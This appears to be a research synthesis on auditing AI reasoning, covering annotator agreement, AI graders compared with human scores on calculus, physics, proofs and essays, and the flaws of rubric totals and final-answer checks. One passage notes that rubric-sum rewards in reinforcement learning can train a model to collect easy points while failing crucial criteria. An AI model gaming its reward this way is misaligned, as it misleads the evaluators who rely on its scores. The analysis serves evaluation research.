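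Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, report a higher rate for science and logic problems, with all three annotators agreeing on 76.4% of 3,595 solutions. This figure seems to describe agreement after discussion, because annotators who disagreed went through up to two rounds in which they saw each other's labels and arguments, and Sun and colleagues credit this process for the high agreement. They also discarded about 15% of solutions. The nine subjects have roughly equal numbers of solutions, but their agreement rates average 81% rather than 76.4%, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

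Some studies report higher agreement. Three evaluators in *PHANTOM RECALL* agreed 89% to 93% of the time when they labeled errors in the steps of puzzle solutions. These percentages include chance agreement, and the evaluators had to mark an error whenever they were unsure. Such a rule can make scorers more consistent, but it also makes them reject more valid steps. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.82 among three annotators, but from only ten chains of reasoning.

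Careful labeling also takes a lot of time. The labels in *Hard2Verify* went through three rounds of review after the initial annotation and took more than 500 hours of work, or over two and a half hours per solution.

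## Can an AI do the scoring?

An audit may cover thousands of answers. In *Hard2Verify*, labeling took over two and a half hours per solution. At that pace, one expert would need more than a year to label 1,000 solutions, and getting independent decisions from three experts would triple the work. An AI grader, meaning a language model that applies a rubric to an answer, is much faster. Song, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Image-native automated scoring of handwritten mathematical responses*, ran one 2,856 times in two days. But speed is useful to an auditor only if the grader scores individual points correctly.

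### How an AI grader works

A program sends the model the question, the rubric, a reference solution, the answer and instructions on how to score. The model returns a decision on each point, usually with a reason, and the points add up to a total. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) describes a fuller system that first splits the rubric into small criteria, each with a maximum number of points. After the scoring, a model compares answers in groups and flags cases where similar reasoning earned different scores, and an instructor reviews the flagged cases. Sapkota and Murshed tested the scoring but not these later checks.

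Researchers set up AI graders in different ways. Song and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the official AP guideline but no worked solution. Other researchers add sample answers with their scores, much as ETS calibrates its readers. Some average the scores of several models or have one model choose between the scores of two others.

Many questions have a reference solution but no rubric. For these, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rubric itself, in five steps:

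1. Group the available reference solutions by approach.
2. Find the group that is most similar to the answer.
3. Break that solution into main steps, according to its key ideas.
4. Divide seven points among the steps, with rules for partial credit.
5. Look for errors in the answer, including contradictions with the reference solution, and award the points.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 don't depend on the answer, so the grader can do them once per question and reuse the results. The method is likely to work less well on an answer that follows none of the collected approaches.

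### Results on student work

Four studies compare AI graders with human scores on work by students:

- Song and colleagues used 408 handwritten answers to parts of AP Calculus questions from 2022 to 2024. College Board had published them with official scores, choosing one strong, one medium and one weak student for each part. In March 2025, o1 scored every answer seven times.
- Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, collected 120 answers to AP Chinese writing tasks from 30 college students. Two AP raters and seven models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1, scored them.
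- In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments*, GPT-5.5 scored 520 handwritten submissions from two stages of the Indian Physics Olympiad and a university quantum mechanics exam.
- OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led report from May 2026, covers 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. The graders were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Work | Favorable result | Unfavorable result |
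|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | Same score as AP readers on 83% of answers (kappa 0.77), within one point on over 95% | Same score on only 75% of answers by medium and weak students |
| AP Chinese | Combining human and AI scores improved reliability | Human raters were more reliable than the models overall |
| Physics exams | Total scores correlated at 0.91 or higher with official ones, and the same five students made the Olympiad team | Same score on only 33% of the question parts that had earned partial credit |
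| Psychology essays | At Cambridge, the models agreed with human markers about as well as two human markers would be expected to agree | Same degree class on 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan |

The calculus result looks less reassuring to an auditor. AP readers gave no points to 89 of the answers, but o1 gave points to 27 of these, nearly a third. Its score differed from the official one in 69 cases and was too high in 52 of them.

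On the strong students' answers, o1 matched the readers 99% of the time. But most of those answers probably earned full marks, in which case a grader that gave full marks to everything would have done nearly as well. The kappa of 0.99 for this group can't rule that out, because the parts are worth different numbers of points. Full marks might be 1 on one part and 3 on another, and kappa counts the matches as real agreement. The 99% figure may therefore be weak evidence of how well o1 would score strong AI models, which also give mostly correct answers. o1 may also have seen some of the published answers and scores in training.

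The physics study has the best evidence on partial credit. GPT-5.5 scored everything twice, and for the second round the researchers instructed it to work page by page and say where it had found the evidence for each point. Its scores exactly matched the examiner's on 63% of the 7,058 question parts in the first round and 70% in the second. Where the examiner had given partial credit, exact agreement rose only from 25% to 33%. Even in the second round, GPT-5.5 gave some credit to 20% of the parts that had officially earned none. The researchers had revised the instructions after studying disagreements on the same scripts, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

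Vague rubrics caused some of the disagreements. One rubric gave half a point for the "correct shape" of a graph of temperature against entropy, without stating which way the lines should curve. GPT-5.5 often awarded it to graphs with the wrong curvature, even though the model solution included the correct graph. Once the rubric stated the curvature, GPT-5.5 stopped doing this in the cases the researchers had identified. For a quantum computing question, the researchers replaced two broad criteria with five specific ones, and exact agreement rose from 15% to 45%.

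Human graders have the same difficulty. The physics study cites an experiment in which four instructors scored 20 written physics answers. On the mid-level answers, their agreement (intraclass correlation) was only 0.28 with a holistic rubric but 0.89 with a checklist. An auditor should therefore make the rubric more specific before blaming a human or AI grader.

### Results on proofs

Proofs are harder to score than most calculus answers because every step has to hold, and a valid proof may look nothing like the reference solution. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares how a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and an AI grader built on OpenAI's o3-mini scored 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The two assistants agreed on the quality of the solution 87% of the time. The AI grader agreed with the graduate assistant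 67% of the time and with the undergraduate assistant 63% of the time.

On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the AI grader agreed with each of them only 33% of the time. It could see the student's earlier parts, so missing context doesn't explain the drop. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that people use discretion when errors carry over from one part to the next, while the model applies the rubric more rigidly. The study used 30 answers from one course and a small model that is now old, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current graders, but carried-forward credit is worth testing separately in any new grader.

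The AI grader often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the two human assistants did. When the assistants disagreed, one had often missed an error. So an auditor shouldn't assume the human is right when a human and an AI grader disagree.

Other AI graders have the opposite problem and are too lenient. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours scoring more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level results on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven models then scored the same proofs. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. The most reliable AI grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

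GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all the proofs, close to the experts' 67.7%, despite its errors on individual proofs. Together with the 38%, these pass rates imply that about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed, and that it failed about 9% of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was even closer to the experts', at 72.2%, because it made more errors in both directions, passing 40% of the flawed proofs and failing 12% of the sound ones.

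How lenient the AI graders were depended on the subject. Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, while Grok 4 scored complex analysis proofs 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think that experts let complex analysis proofs omit routine steps that AI graders require. If so, both kinds of error may come from judging how complete a proof looks, which would let a polished proof with a hidden gap pass and take points from a correct but terse one.

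Reference solutions and specific rubrics help an AI score solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues tested their method on AI solutions to 2025 olympiad problems and to 90 older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist. The table shows how closely Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| What the grader had | 2025 olympiads | IMO shortlist |
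|---|---|---|
| Problem and answer only | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Also a similar reference solution | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Also a rubric generated from it | 0.67–0.73 | 0.64–0.72 |

The ranges cover four versions of the rubric. On the 2025 problems, the best version reduced the average error from 2.3 to 1.3 points out of 7. Without references, Gemini gave too much credit to solutions that made little or no progress. Averaging repeated runs of the simple grader didn't consistently help, so the improvement didn't come just from more computation. An average error of 1.3 points is still too large for an auditor who wants to know whether one particular step was right.

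Gonzalez and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stricter rubric made little difference. When they told GPT-5.2 Pro to penalize the use of advanced theorems without derivation, the correlation between its scores and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67. This is probably because the stricter rubric changed a general standard, while the rubrics that helped in olympiad mathematics and physics described what an answer to one particular question must contain.

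### Marks pulled to the middle

OpRaise found that every model tended to mark an essay below 75 when a human had given it 75, and above 50 when a human had given it 50. Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, warned in a University of Cambridge announcement (2026) that relying heavily on such grading "underestimates brilliance". In a smaller study, Smith, Shore and Francis had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays. They found the same pattern, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, and one essay's mark differed from the human one by 40 points.

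Part of this pattern would appear even if the AI grader were perfect. Human marks contain random error, so some essays with a 75 were lucky and deserved less. If human marks have a reliability of 0.6, a perfect grader's marks would have only √0.6, or 77%, of the spread of the human marks. In OpRaise's results, the spread of AI marks ranged from 47% to 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and university. Random error in the human marks could explain the higher figures, but it would explain the 47% only if their reliability were as low as about 0.22, so at least some of the AI graders probably do avoid extreme marks.

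Showing an AI grader some scored examples can reduce its average error without fixing how it ranks the essays. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark sets of short physics essays out of 100. Without examples, the models' average errors ranged from about 10 to 25 marks. After seeing five sets of essays with their marks, the models were off by only 3 to 6 marks on average, but their rankings still had almost no relation to the human ranking. A grader can achieve such a small error by giving every essay a mark close to the average.

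The human markers hardly agreed on the order either, with an average rank correlation of 0.05 between them. No grader could have matched them well, so the essays provide little evidence about whether the models can recognize quality. They do show that an auditor should check both whether an AI grader's average is right and whether it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The rare terrible answer matters most in an audit, and a grader that avoids extreme marks will score it as mediocre.

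### Style, strictness and deference

In OpRaise's study, the AI graders gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. The effects were small, but human marks showed almost none. In *QEDBench*, two of the seven graders gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. An auditor who compares two models using a grader that favors such features could mistake a difference in writing style for a difference in reasoning.

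An AI grader's strictness depends partly on its prompt. Sapkota and Murshed had six model configurations, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, score 28 discrete mathematics exams. With a strict prompt, the models withheld credit for partly correct ideas. A more generous prompt cut the average error per question by 15% to 24%, depending on the configuration, but it didn't always improve the ranking of students. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the total score fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation with human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34.

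If an AI grader treats a missing unit and a false physical assumption as equally bad, a strong model's list of failures will be mostly missing units. An expert could judge how important each error is if the grader described the errors separately from deciding how many points to deduct.

Graders may also penalize a valid method because it differs from the reference solution, as o3-mini sometimes did in the teaching-assistant study. Relying on the reference is even riskier when it is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with 1,151 AI-written answers to school and textbook physics questions, using five models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They corrupted the reference solutions, for example by flipping a sign or changing a number by a factor of ten.

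| What the graders had | Average error, as a share of the available marks |
|---|---|
| No solution | 12.7% |
| Correct solution | 8.3% |
| False solution | 31.6% |

These are the errors of the five models' average mark. A single human marker's average error was 5.1%, measured against the majority of three markers. When the reference solution was wrong, the AI graders often gave correct answers almost no marks. This was partly because their instructions required strict marking against the solution, although they also allowed credit for correct alternative methods. Huang found errors in the official solutions to the 2025 physics olympiad, so an expert should check every reference solution before an AI grader uses it thousands of times.

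### Repeatable is not the same as accurate

When OpRaise had the models mark 100 of the essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Few human markers could be that consistent, but the models often disagreed with human markers about the degree class.

In the calculus study, AP readers gave one answer to a 2022 question no points, but o1 gave it 4 points in six of its seven runs. Repeated scoring would have made an auditor more confident in the wrong score. Across all the answers, Cronbach's alpha for the seven runs was 0.99, which shows only that o1 was consistent with itself. The student's notation was unclear, and o1 seems to have credited fragments that looked right. When Song and colleagues told o1 to judge the answer as a whole, it gave the correct score of zero.

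Agreement between different models can mislead in the same way. Each pair of OpRaise's models had a weighted kappa above 0.74, compared with 0.33 to 0.61 between the models' combined marks and the human marks. Some of that gap comes from random error in the human marks, but the models also share some biases, such as sensitivity to style.

### Can a model grade its own family?

AI companies release models in families, such as GPT or Claude, and an AI grader might favor answers from its own family. Gonzalez and colleagues tested for this in *QEDBench*, where the graders and the models that wrote the proofs came from overlapping families. After adjusting for the experts' score for each proof and each grader's usual strictness, they found that belonging to the same family changed the score by between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. The general leniency of some graders was much larger,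 reaching 0.36 in combinatorics. One weakness of the test is that GPT-5.2 Pro helped draft the rubrics, though human experts revised them.

Mahdavi and colleagues provide weaker evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded IMO shortlist solutions, all of which it had written, and 2025 solutions from a dozen models. It agreed with human graders about equally well on both sets. The sets have different problems and human scoring scales, so this comparison could have missed a small preference by Gemini for its own solutions.

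A more serious risk is that the grader will make the same mistake as the model it is grading, which can happen even when its average bias is near zero. Using a grader from another model family should reduce this risk but can't eliminate it, since four models from four companies misread the same graph in the AP Physics study. Giving the grader an expert-checked reference solution is probably a better safeguard, because the grader can then detect an error it would have made itself.

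### Which scoring jobs to delegate

An AI grader can already check a specific result, such as the number that earns P2 in the 2025 calculus question, against a verified answer. When given correct solutions, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error of 6.5% of the marks on the short physics questions, not far from the human markers' 5.1%. An expert should still check a sample of the AI grader's decisions and any correct answer in an unexpected form.

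An AI grader can also act as a second reader, with a person making the final decision and looking again wherever the grader disagrees. OpRaise's advisers and the physics study both favor this role. Their main concern is fairness to students, which doesn't arise when the examinee is a model. But an auditor has a similar reason for caution, because someone may rely on a solution that the grader wrongly passed.

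In a large audit, an AI grader is most useful for choosing what experts should read. If a strong model wrote 1,000 proofs, 50 of them flawed, a grader with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates in *QEDBench* would reject about 115, of which 31 would be flawed. Experts could find those 31 by reading 115 proofs instead of 1,000. But the other 19 flawed proofs would be among the 885 that passed, so experts would also need to read a random sample of the 885 to estimate how many the grader had missed. The grader might miss more if the model's errors were subtler than those in *QEDBench*, or fewer if the grader were a newer model.

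The grader's confidence is only a partial guide to which answers need checking. On the final-stage Olympiad papers, GPT-5.5 graded 1,724 of 1,898 question parts with high confidence and didn't flag them for review. Its score still differed from the official one by more than a point on 87 of them. The study's rounded percentages imply about 147 such disagreements in all, so roughly 60% were on parts graded with high confidence and not flagged.

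Experts should still decide how much partial credit an answer deserves, whether an unfamiliar method works, whether a missing step matters, and how to treat an error that carries over to later parts. These decisions take up much of an expert's time, so delegating the rest to an AI grader will save less work than one might expect from its speed.

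## What does a rubric score hide, and what does a final-answer check miss?

Whether a person or an AI grader does the scoring, the auditor often sees only a total. A real answer from the 2025 AP Calculus AB exam shows how much a total can leave out. College Board published three students' answers to Question 1, the one about the invasive plant, with a comment on every point. Sample 1B earned seven of the nine points:

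| Part | Student's final answer | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.778 (right) | 2 of 2 |
| B | Wrong | 1 of 2, without P4 |
| C | 0 (right) | 2 of 2 |
| D | 11.442 (right) | 2 of 3, without P8 |

In part B, the student found the average rate of change correctly but boxed the wrong time, which a final-answer check would catch. In part D, the student gave the right time but supported it only by noting that A′ changes from positive to negative, which doesn't rule out a higher value elsewhere in the interval. A final-answer check would miss this gap, which shows only in the missing P8.

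The total of 7 doesn't show either problem. Another student could earn 7 with all four final answers right by writing only the number in part A (losing P1) and giving the same weak justification in part D. A student who set everything up correctly but made calculator errors in parts A and B would also earn 7, with only two of the four answers right.

A weak justification matters even when the answer is right, because the same reasoning can fail on other questions. Suppose students had to find the maximum of f(t) = t³ − 6t² + 9t between t = 0 and t = 5. The derivative changes from positive to negative at t = 1, where f is 4, but f reaches 20 at t = 5. A student who stops at the sign change would get this question wrong, even though the same method gives the right answer to Question 1. Weak justifications are common even among stronger students. Question 1 also appeared on the more advanced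 BC exam, where, according to Taylor, 37% of students earned P9 for the right time but only 18% earned P8. At least half of the BC students with the right answer therefore hadn't justified it adequately.

### How strengths offset a failure

A rubric total is a sum, so points earned in one place make up for points lost in another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that every weighted average has this weakness. Suppose one requirement is critical and has weight w. System A fails it completely but meets all the others perfectly, so it scores 1 − w. System B meets every requirement to the same partial degree b, so it scores b. A ranks above B whenever b is less than 1 − w.

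On a nine-point question, a solution that misses only the final result gets 8/9, so it scores higher than one that gets the result right but loses two points elsewhere. According to the paper, a combined score can rank systems that already meet a critical requirement, but can't establish that they meet it.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures "failure score retention", the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core requirement and meeting all the others. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, it equals 1 minus the weight of the lightest core requirement. The average was 0.95 across 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks.

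If all nine points of the calculus question count as core requirements, a solution that misses one scores 8/9, or 0.89. Missing one point in the whole 54-point free-response section gives 0.98. The measure rises almost automatically as a rubric gets longer. This is a problem for an auditor, because splitting a solution into more points makes an error easier to locate but means that each error lowers the score less.

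Unequal weights could fix this if the most important requirements had the heaviest weights. But less essential requirements tended to carry more weight in ten of the 48 rubrics where Aich and colleagues could compare weight with importance. GPT-5.5 judged importance by playing a panel of experts, so human experts might have found more or fewer such rubrics.

Offsetting also affects training. Some developers use rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce whatever earns more reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when the reward is a weighted sum, meeting several easy criteria can make up for failing a crucial one. A model trained this way might become better at collecting easy points than at getting the important things right, and an auditor who used a similar rubric would overestimate the model.

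One remedy is to make some criteria compulsory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward drops to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If the four answer points on Question 1 were essential, Sample 1B would fall from 7 to 0 because of part B. Nobody could mistake a 0 for success, but a blank page would get the same score.

Averages over many answers hide even more. Seven points out of nine is 78%. Suppose three models each answer 100 nine-point questions, and each question asks for a single result:

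| Model | Scores | Average | Right results | Complete, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 perfect answers and 22 with no points | 78% | 78 | 78 |
| B | Every answer loses two points, including the one for the result | 78% | 0 | 0 |
| C | Every answer loses two points for justification | 78% | 100 | 0 |

Model A is useful to anyone who can recognize its failures. Model B never gives a right result, while Model C always does, but someone else has to complete its argument. Publishing the spread of scores as well as the average would distinguish A from the other two, but not B from C, because both have 100 scores of 7. An auditor needs either the record of each point or a final-answer check to tell B from C.

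### False statements that earn full credit

Even a record of every point omits some errors, because readers must ignore them under the guidelines. Part A of Question 1 asks for the average of C over four weeks, which is the integral of C from 0 to 4 (about 11.113) divided by 4. One sample response in the College Board guideline incorrectly sets the integral itself equal to 2.778, but it earns both points because readers treat the correct average as evidence that the student divided by 4. Another sample response earns both points even though it calls the result an "average velocity" in a question about acres.

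This is reasonable for students, who probably did the division on a calculator and wrote the equation carelessly. But if the same equation appeared in an AI solution, someone who reused the stated value of the integral in a later calculation would be wrong by a factor of four.

The guideline is much stricter about rounding. Answers must be accurate to three decimal places, so a student who writes a correct integral, divides by 4 and reports 2.78 loses P2, while the student with the false equation keeps it. An auditor who counted lost points would record a failure for the sound solution but not for the false equation.

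A student who writes only "2.778" in part A loses P1 but keeps P2. The lost point shows that the student didn't write down a method, but not whether they had a valid one.

Question 2, about the region between two curves f and g, has similar rules. Under College Board's guideline, a student can write in part A that the integral of f − g is 5.137 and earn both points, even though the integral is −5.137 because g is the upper curve. Students can earn the answer points for three of the question's four numerical or symbolic results without showing any work.

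Students can earn some points on Question 2 for expressions that have the right form but the wrong content. Part B describes a solid whose cross sections are rectangles with sides x and g − f, so the integral for its volume contains x(g − f). Taylor reports that many students wrote (g − f)² instead, which describes squares. They still earned P3, because the guideline accepts any product of two nonconstant factors if one of them is x or g − f. They lost only P4, the point for the answer. A reader who saw P3 in the record might wrongly conclude that the student had understood the shape of the solid.

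In part C, students write an integral for the volume of the solid that forms when the region rotates about the line y = −2. A student who rotates it about y = −5 can still earn P5 for the form of the integrand and P7 for the limits, constant and differential, losing only one of the three points. But Taylor reports that students who rotated it about y = 0 earned none. The misunderstanding may be the same in both cases, but the score depends on which wrong line the student chose. Comparing the final expression with the correct one would show that both answers are wrong.

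### Process scores and answer scores

Xu, Gao and colleagues (*PHYSELITE*, August 2026) scored the same AI solutions by rubric and by final answer to find out how much the choice of check matters. They tested 18 models on 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems, in Chinese and English, taken from the training materials of Chinese students who had won first prizes in competitions.

The answer score is the percentage of problems on which the final answer matches the reference. For the process score, an AI grader divides the model's solution into key steps and gives each one a grade:

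- 1 if the step is correct
- 0.5 if it has the right idea but contains a slip, lacks a condition or is incomplete
- 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant

The solution's process score is the average of these grades. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each score every solution, and Xu and colleagues average the three scores.

Unlike an AP guideline, this method has no fixed list of points, so graders can follow a model's own approach. But the score depends on how the grader divides the solution. A solution with four correct steps and one wrong one scores 0.80. If the grader splits each correct step in two, the same solution scores 8/9, or 0.89.

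Xu and colleagues checked the process scores against human experts' grades for 800 solutions. A second expert independently graded 400 of these, and the paper reports an agreement of 0.95 between the two experts without defining the measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the AI graders' score and the human score ranged from 0.06 in mechanics to 0.13 in optics.

Gaps of this size are tolerable in an average over thousands of problems, where many of the errors cancel out, but they are more serious for a single solution. In a five-step solution, a gap of 0.1 equals half the credit for one step. The check also compares scores for whole solutions, so it doesn't show whether the AI graders and the experts took off credit for the same step. In one published disagreement, GPT-5.2 gave half credit to an entropy calculation because the solution hadn't explained the reversible path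 behind the formula. The expert gave full credit because the formula needs only the starting and final states.

The table shows the results for the two models with the most right answers and for the human comparison group. The last column is a lower bound on the average process score of solutions with wrong answers, calculated by assuming that every solution with a right answer had a perfect process score. For Claude, the calculation is (49.6 − 28.1) / (100 − 28.1) = 0.30.

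| | Answer score | Process score | Least average process score when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 33.7 | 47.6 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 30 |
| People | 48.5 | 65.2 | 32 |

Claude had the highest process score of the 18 models, but Grok had the most right answers. Grok was the better choice for someone who planned to use the answers directly, though Claude might have been better for checking and repairing the working.

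Claude's lead on process is small, and part of it may come from half credit. When one of Claude's steps fell short, the grader gave it partial credit 46% of the time, the highest rate for any model. Claude was also the model that most often got everything right except the last step. Typical mistakes there were a wrong sign or a bad substitution, which lower a process score only slightly but still make the answer wrong. Claude's lead may also come from being one of its own graders. The paper reports only the size of the graders' errors, not their direction, so readers can't tell whether any grader favored its own solutions.

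The human scores overstate how well a typical student would do, because two or three trained competitors attempted each problem and Xu and colleagues kept only the best score. Some of the students also had calculators, while the models had no tools in the main test. When Claude could run Python code on a sample of 400 problems, its answer score rose by 15.0 percentage points and its process score by 9.3. The sample had an unusually high share of numerical and equation answers, so the gain on the full set might be smaller.

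The paper's numbers are not entirely consistent. The text puts Claude's process score at about 2.1 times its answer score, but the figures in the results table give a ratio of 1.8. Weighted by the number of problems, the table's answer scores by subject average 31.6 for Grok and 25.5 for Claude, which is two to three points below the overall scores. Grok scores higher than Claude either way. Both models are now out of date, so the gap between their process and answer scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

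### Credit for work built on a mistake

Carried-forward credit is one reason a solution with a wrong answer can have a high process score. On the calculus exam, the student who wrote g(12) = −18 could lose only one point despite finding the wrong minimum. Xu and colleagues describe a similar case from Claude Opus 4.6.

The problem gives a graph of how much light passes through a coated glass plate at different frequencies, and asks for the thickness of the coating. Light reflecting inside the coating produces regular peaks in the graph, and the thickness depends on the spacing between them. The grades from GPT-5.2 were:

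| Step | What Claude did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified the effect that causes the peaks | 1 |
| 2 | Derived the frequencies of the peaks | 1 |
| 3 | Derived the formula for their spacing | 1 |
| 4 | Read the spacing as 10 terahertz instead of about 2.35 | 0 |
| 5 | Calculated a thickness of 11.5 micrometers | 0.5 |

The coating is actually about 50 micrometers thick, more than four times the solution's answer, yet the process score is 0.70. If the grader had given full credit for the correct calculation in step 5, as AP readers often do, the score would be 0.80. If the grader had counted every step that depends on a mistake as wrong, as in *Hard2Verify*, it would be 0.60. All three scores are defensible, but a reader couldn't tell from any of them that the thickness is so far off.

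The grader wasn't consistent about inherited errors either. In another problem, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote 27/4 instead of 21/4 in an expression for the heat a gas absorbs, then integrated the wrong expression correctly. GPT-5.2 gave this integration no credit, although it had given half credit to Claude's calculation from the misread graph. A difference between the two models' process scores could therefore come from inconsistent grading as well as from their reasoning.

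The incorrect expression in the Qwen solution also implied that the gas changes from absorbing to releasing heat at a volume of 9/8 V₀, which is impossible because the gas never expands beyond V₀ on that path. A competent engineer would probably have noticed this. The process score doesn't reflect the missed check, because it covers only the steps written in the solution.

### When a right answer gets full marks

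Some evaluations use steps only to add credit. In *HIPHO* (2025), Yu, Wan and colleagues tested 30 models on 13 physics olympiad exams from 2024 and 2025. Seven of the exams had official marking schemes, which an AI grader used to award points for steps. The score for a problem was:

problem score = max(answer score, step score)

A wrong answer can earn partial credit, but a right answer earns full marks whatever the working looks like, even if it was a lucky guess. This rule avoids penalizing skipped steps, but it also means that the step score can't catch the errors a final-answer check misses, which are those in solutions that still reach the right answer.

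AP readers don't grade by the HiPhO rule, although Yu and colleagues say it follows human grading conventions. In part D of Question 1, the student who wrote Sample 1C gave the right time without any calculus to justify it and earned neither P8 nor P9. If each part were scored by the HiPhO rule, this student would earn all three points for part D instead of one. Sample 1B would rise from 7 points to 8, and its score would no longer reflect its weak justification.

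The grading instructions in *Code2Math* (2026) take the opposite approach. A solution gets 0 if its final answer is wrong or the logic behind it is fundamentally wrong, and 0.5 if it has only minor flaws. These rules penalize lucky guesses, but they also give 0 to a nearly perfect solution with a sign error in the last line.

### How often are right answers badly reasoned?

The HiPhO rule would do little harm if models rarely reached right answers through bad reasoning. The best evidence from 2025 on how often they do is *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of 5,062 AI-written proofs by Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues. Thirteen people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or reached the last stages of selection for it, judged whether each proof was valid.

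One part of the collection uses problems from 2025 competitions in which students submit only a final answer. Dekoninck and colleagues had the judges examine the working in solutions with correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 performed about equally well on final answers alone. When a solution also needed a valid proof, Gemini lost only 8% of its accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%.

The paper reports that 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. This seems to be a share of all o3's attempts, including those with wrong answers. The share of right answers with invalid proofs was therefore probably closer to 30% than to the 40% that the figure would imply if it covered only right answers.

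Errors by the judges could explain much of Gemini's smaller loss, but they are far too rare to explain the result for o3. Two judges scored about 10% of the whole collection and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. From this, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If judges reject 5% of valid proofs and accept 5% of invalid ones, a true rate of about 3% invalid proofs would produce an observed rate of 8%. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the judges may have accepted more bad proofs than they rejected good ones, in which case Gemini's true rate would be higher.

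In one proof, DeepSeek R1 reached a true conclusion through an invalid step. For three positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, R1 was working on the sum of (a + b)/(a + b + 1) and the two similar fractions. It showed that this sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c, and that S is at least 3. It follows that 3 − S/3 is at most 2, but R1 wrote that it is at least 2 and concluded that the sum of the fractions is too. That sum is in fact at least 2, so checking only the conclusion would miss the error.

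Much weaker models do worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 solutions from three small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the right answers had reasoning that scored below 0.8 on the study's scale. These percentages depend on that cutoff and are probably weak evidence about the strongest models.

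The most recent evidence comes from the 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in which Yeadon and colleagues located the first false step. The models reached the right answer in 154 of them, and 24 of those solutions (16%) contained a reasoning error. Most of these errors had no effect on the answer:

| Kind of error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| The model made the error in an approach it abandoned, or repaired it before the end | 8 |
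| The error was in an additional claim that the answer didn't need | 7 |
| The calculation was wrong, but not by enough to change the answer | 7 |
| The argument for the answer failed | 2 |

Only two of the 154 right answers (1.3%) therefore lacked a valid argument. One question asked whether a mute attached to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered that the mute lowers it because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

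Both answers were easy to reach by luck, because a direction has only two possibilities and a small count has only a few. A model is very unlikely to arrive at t = 11.442 by accident, so a final-answer check is much stronger evidence when the answer could have taken many values. The calculus guideline guards against lucky answers in part C of Question 1, where the answer is 0, by allowing the answer point only if the student wrote the limit of the right function.

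These results are good evidence for the final-answer check. It would have caught all 83 solutions with wrong answers and missed only two whose argument for the answer failed. For someone who needs only the answer to a question of this kind, checking it against a reliable key would catch nearly every serious failure.

The drop from o3's 30% to 1.3% should not be read simply as progress. Yeadon and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it leads to a false statement, but a proof can fail because it leaves out too much. The lead author also had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions, and the labelers knew the right answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to overlook. Readers of a mathematical proof want the argument, so an error in it matters even when the conclusion is unaffected.

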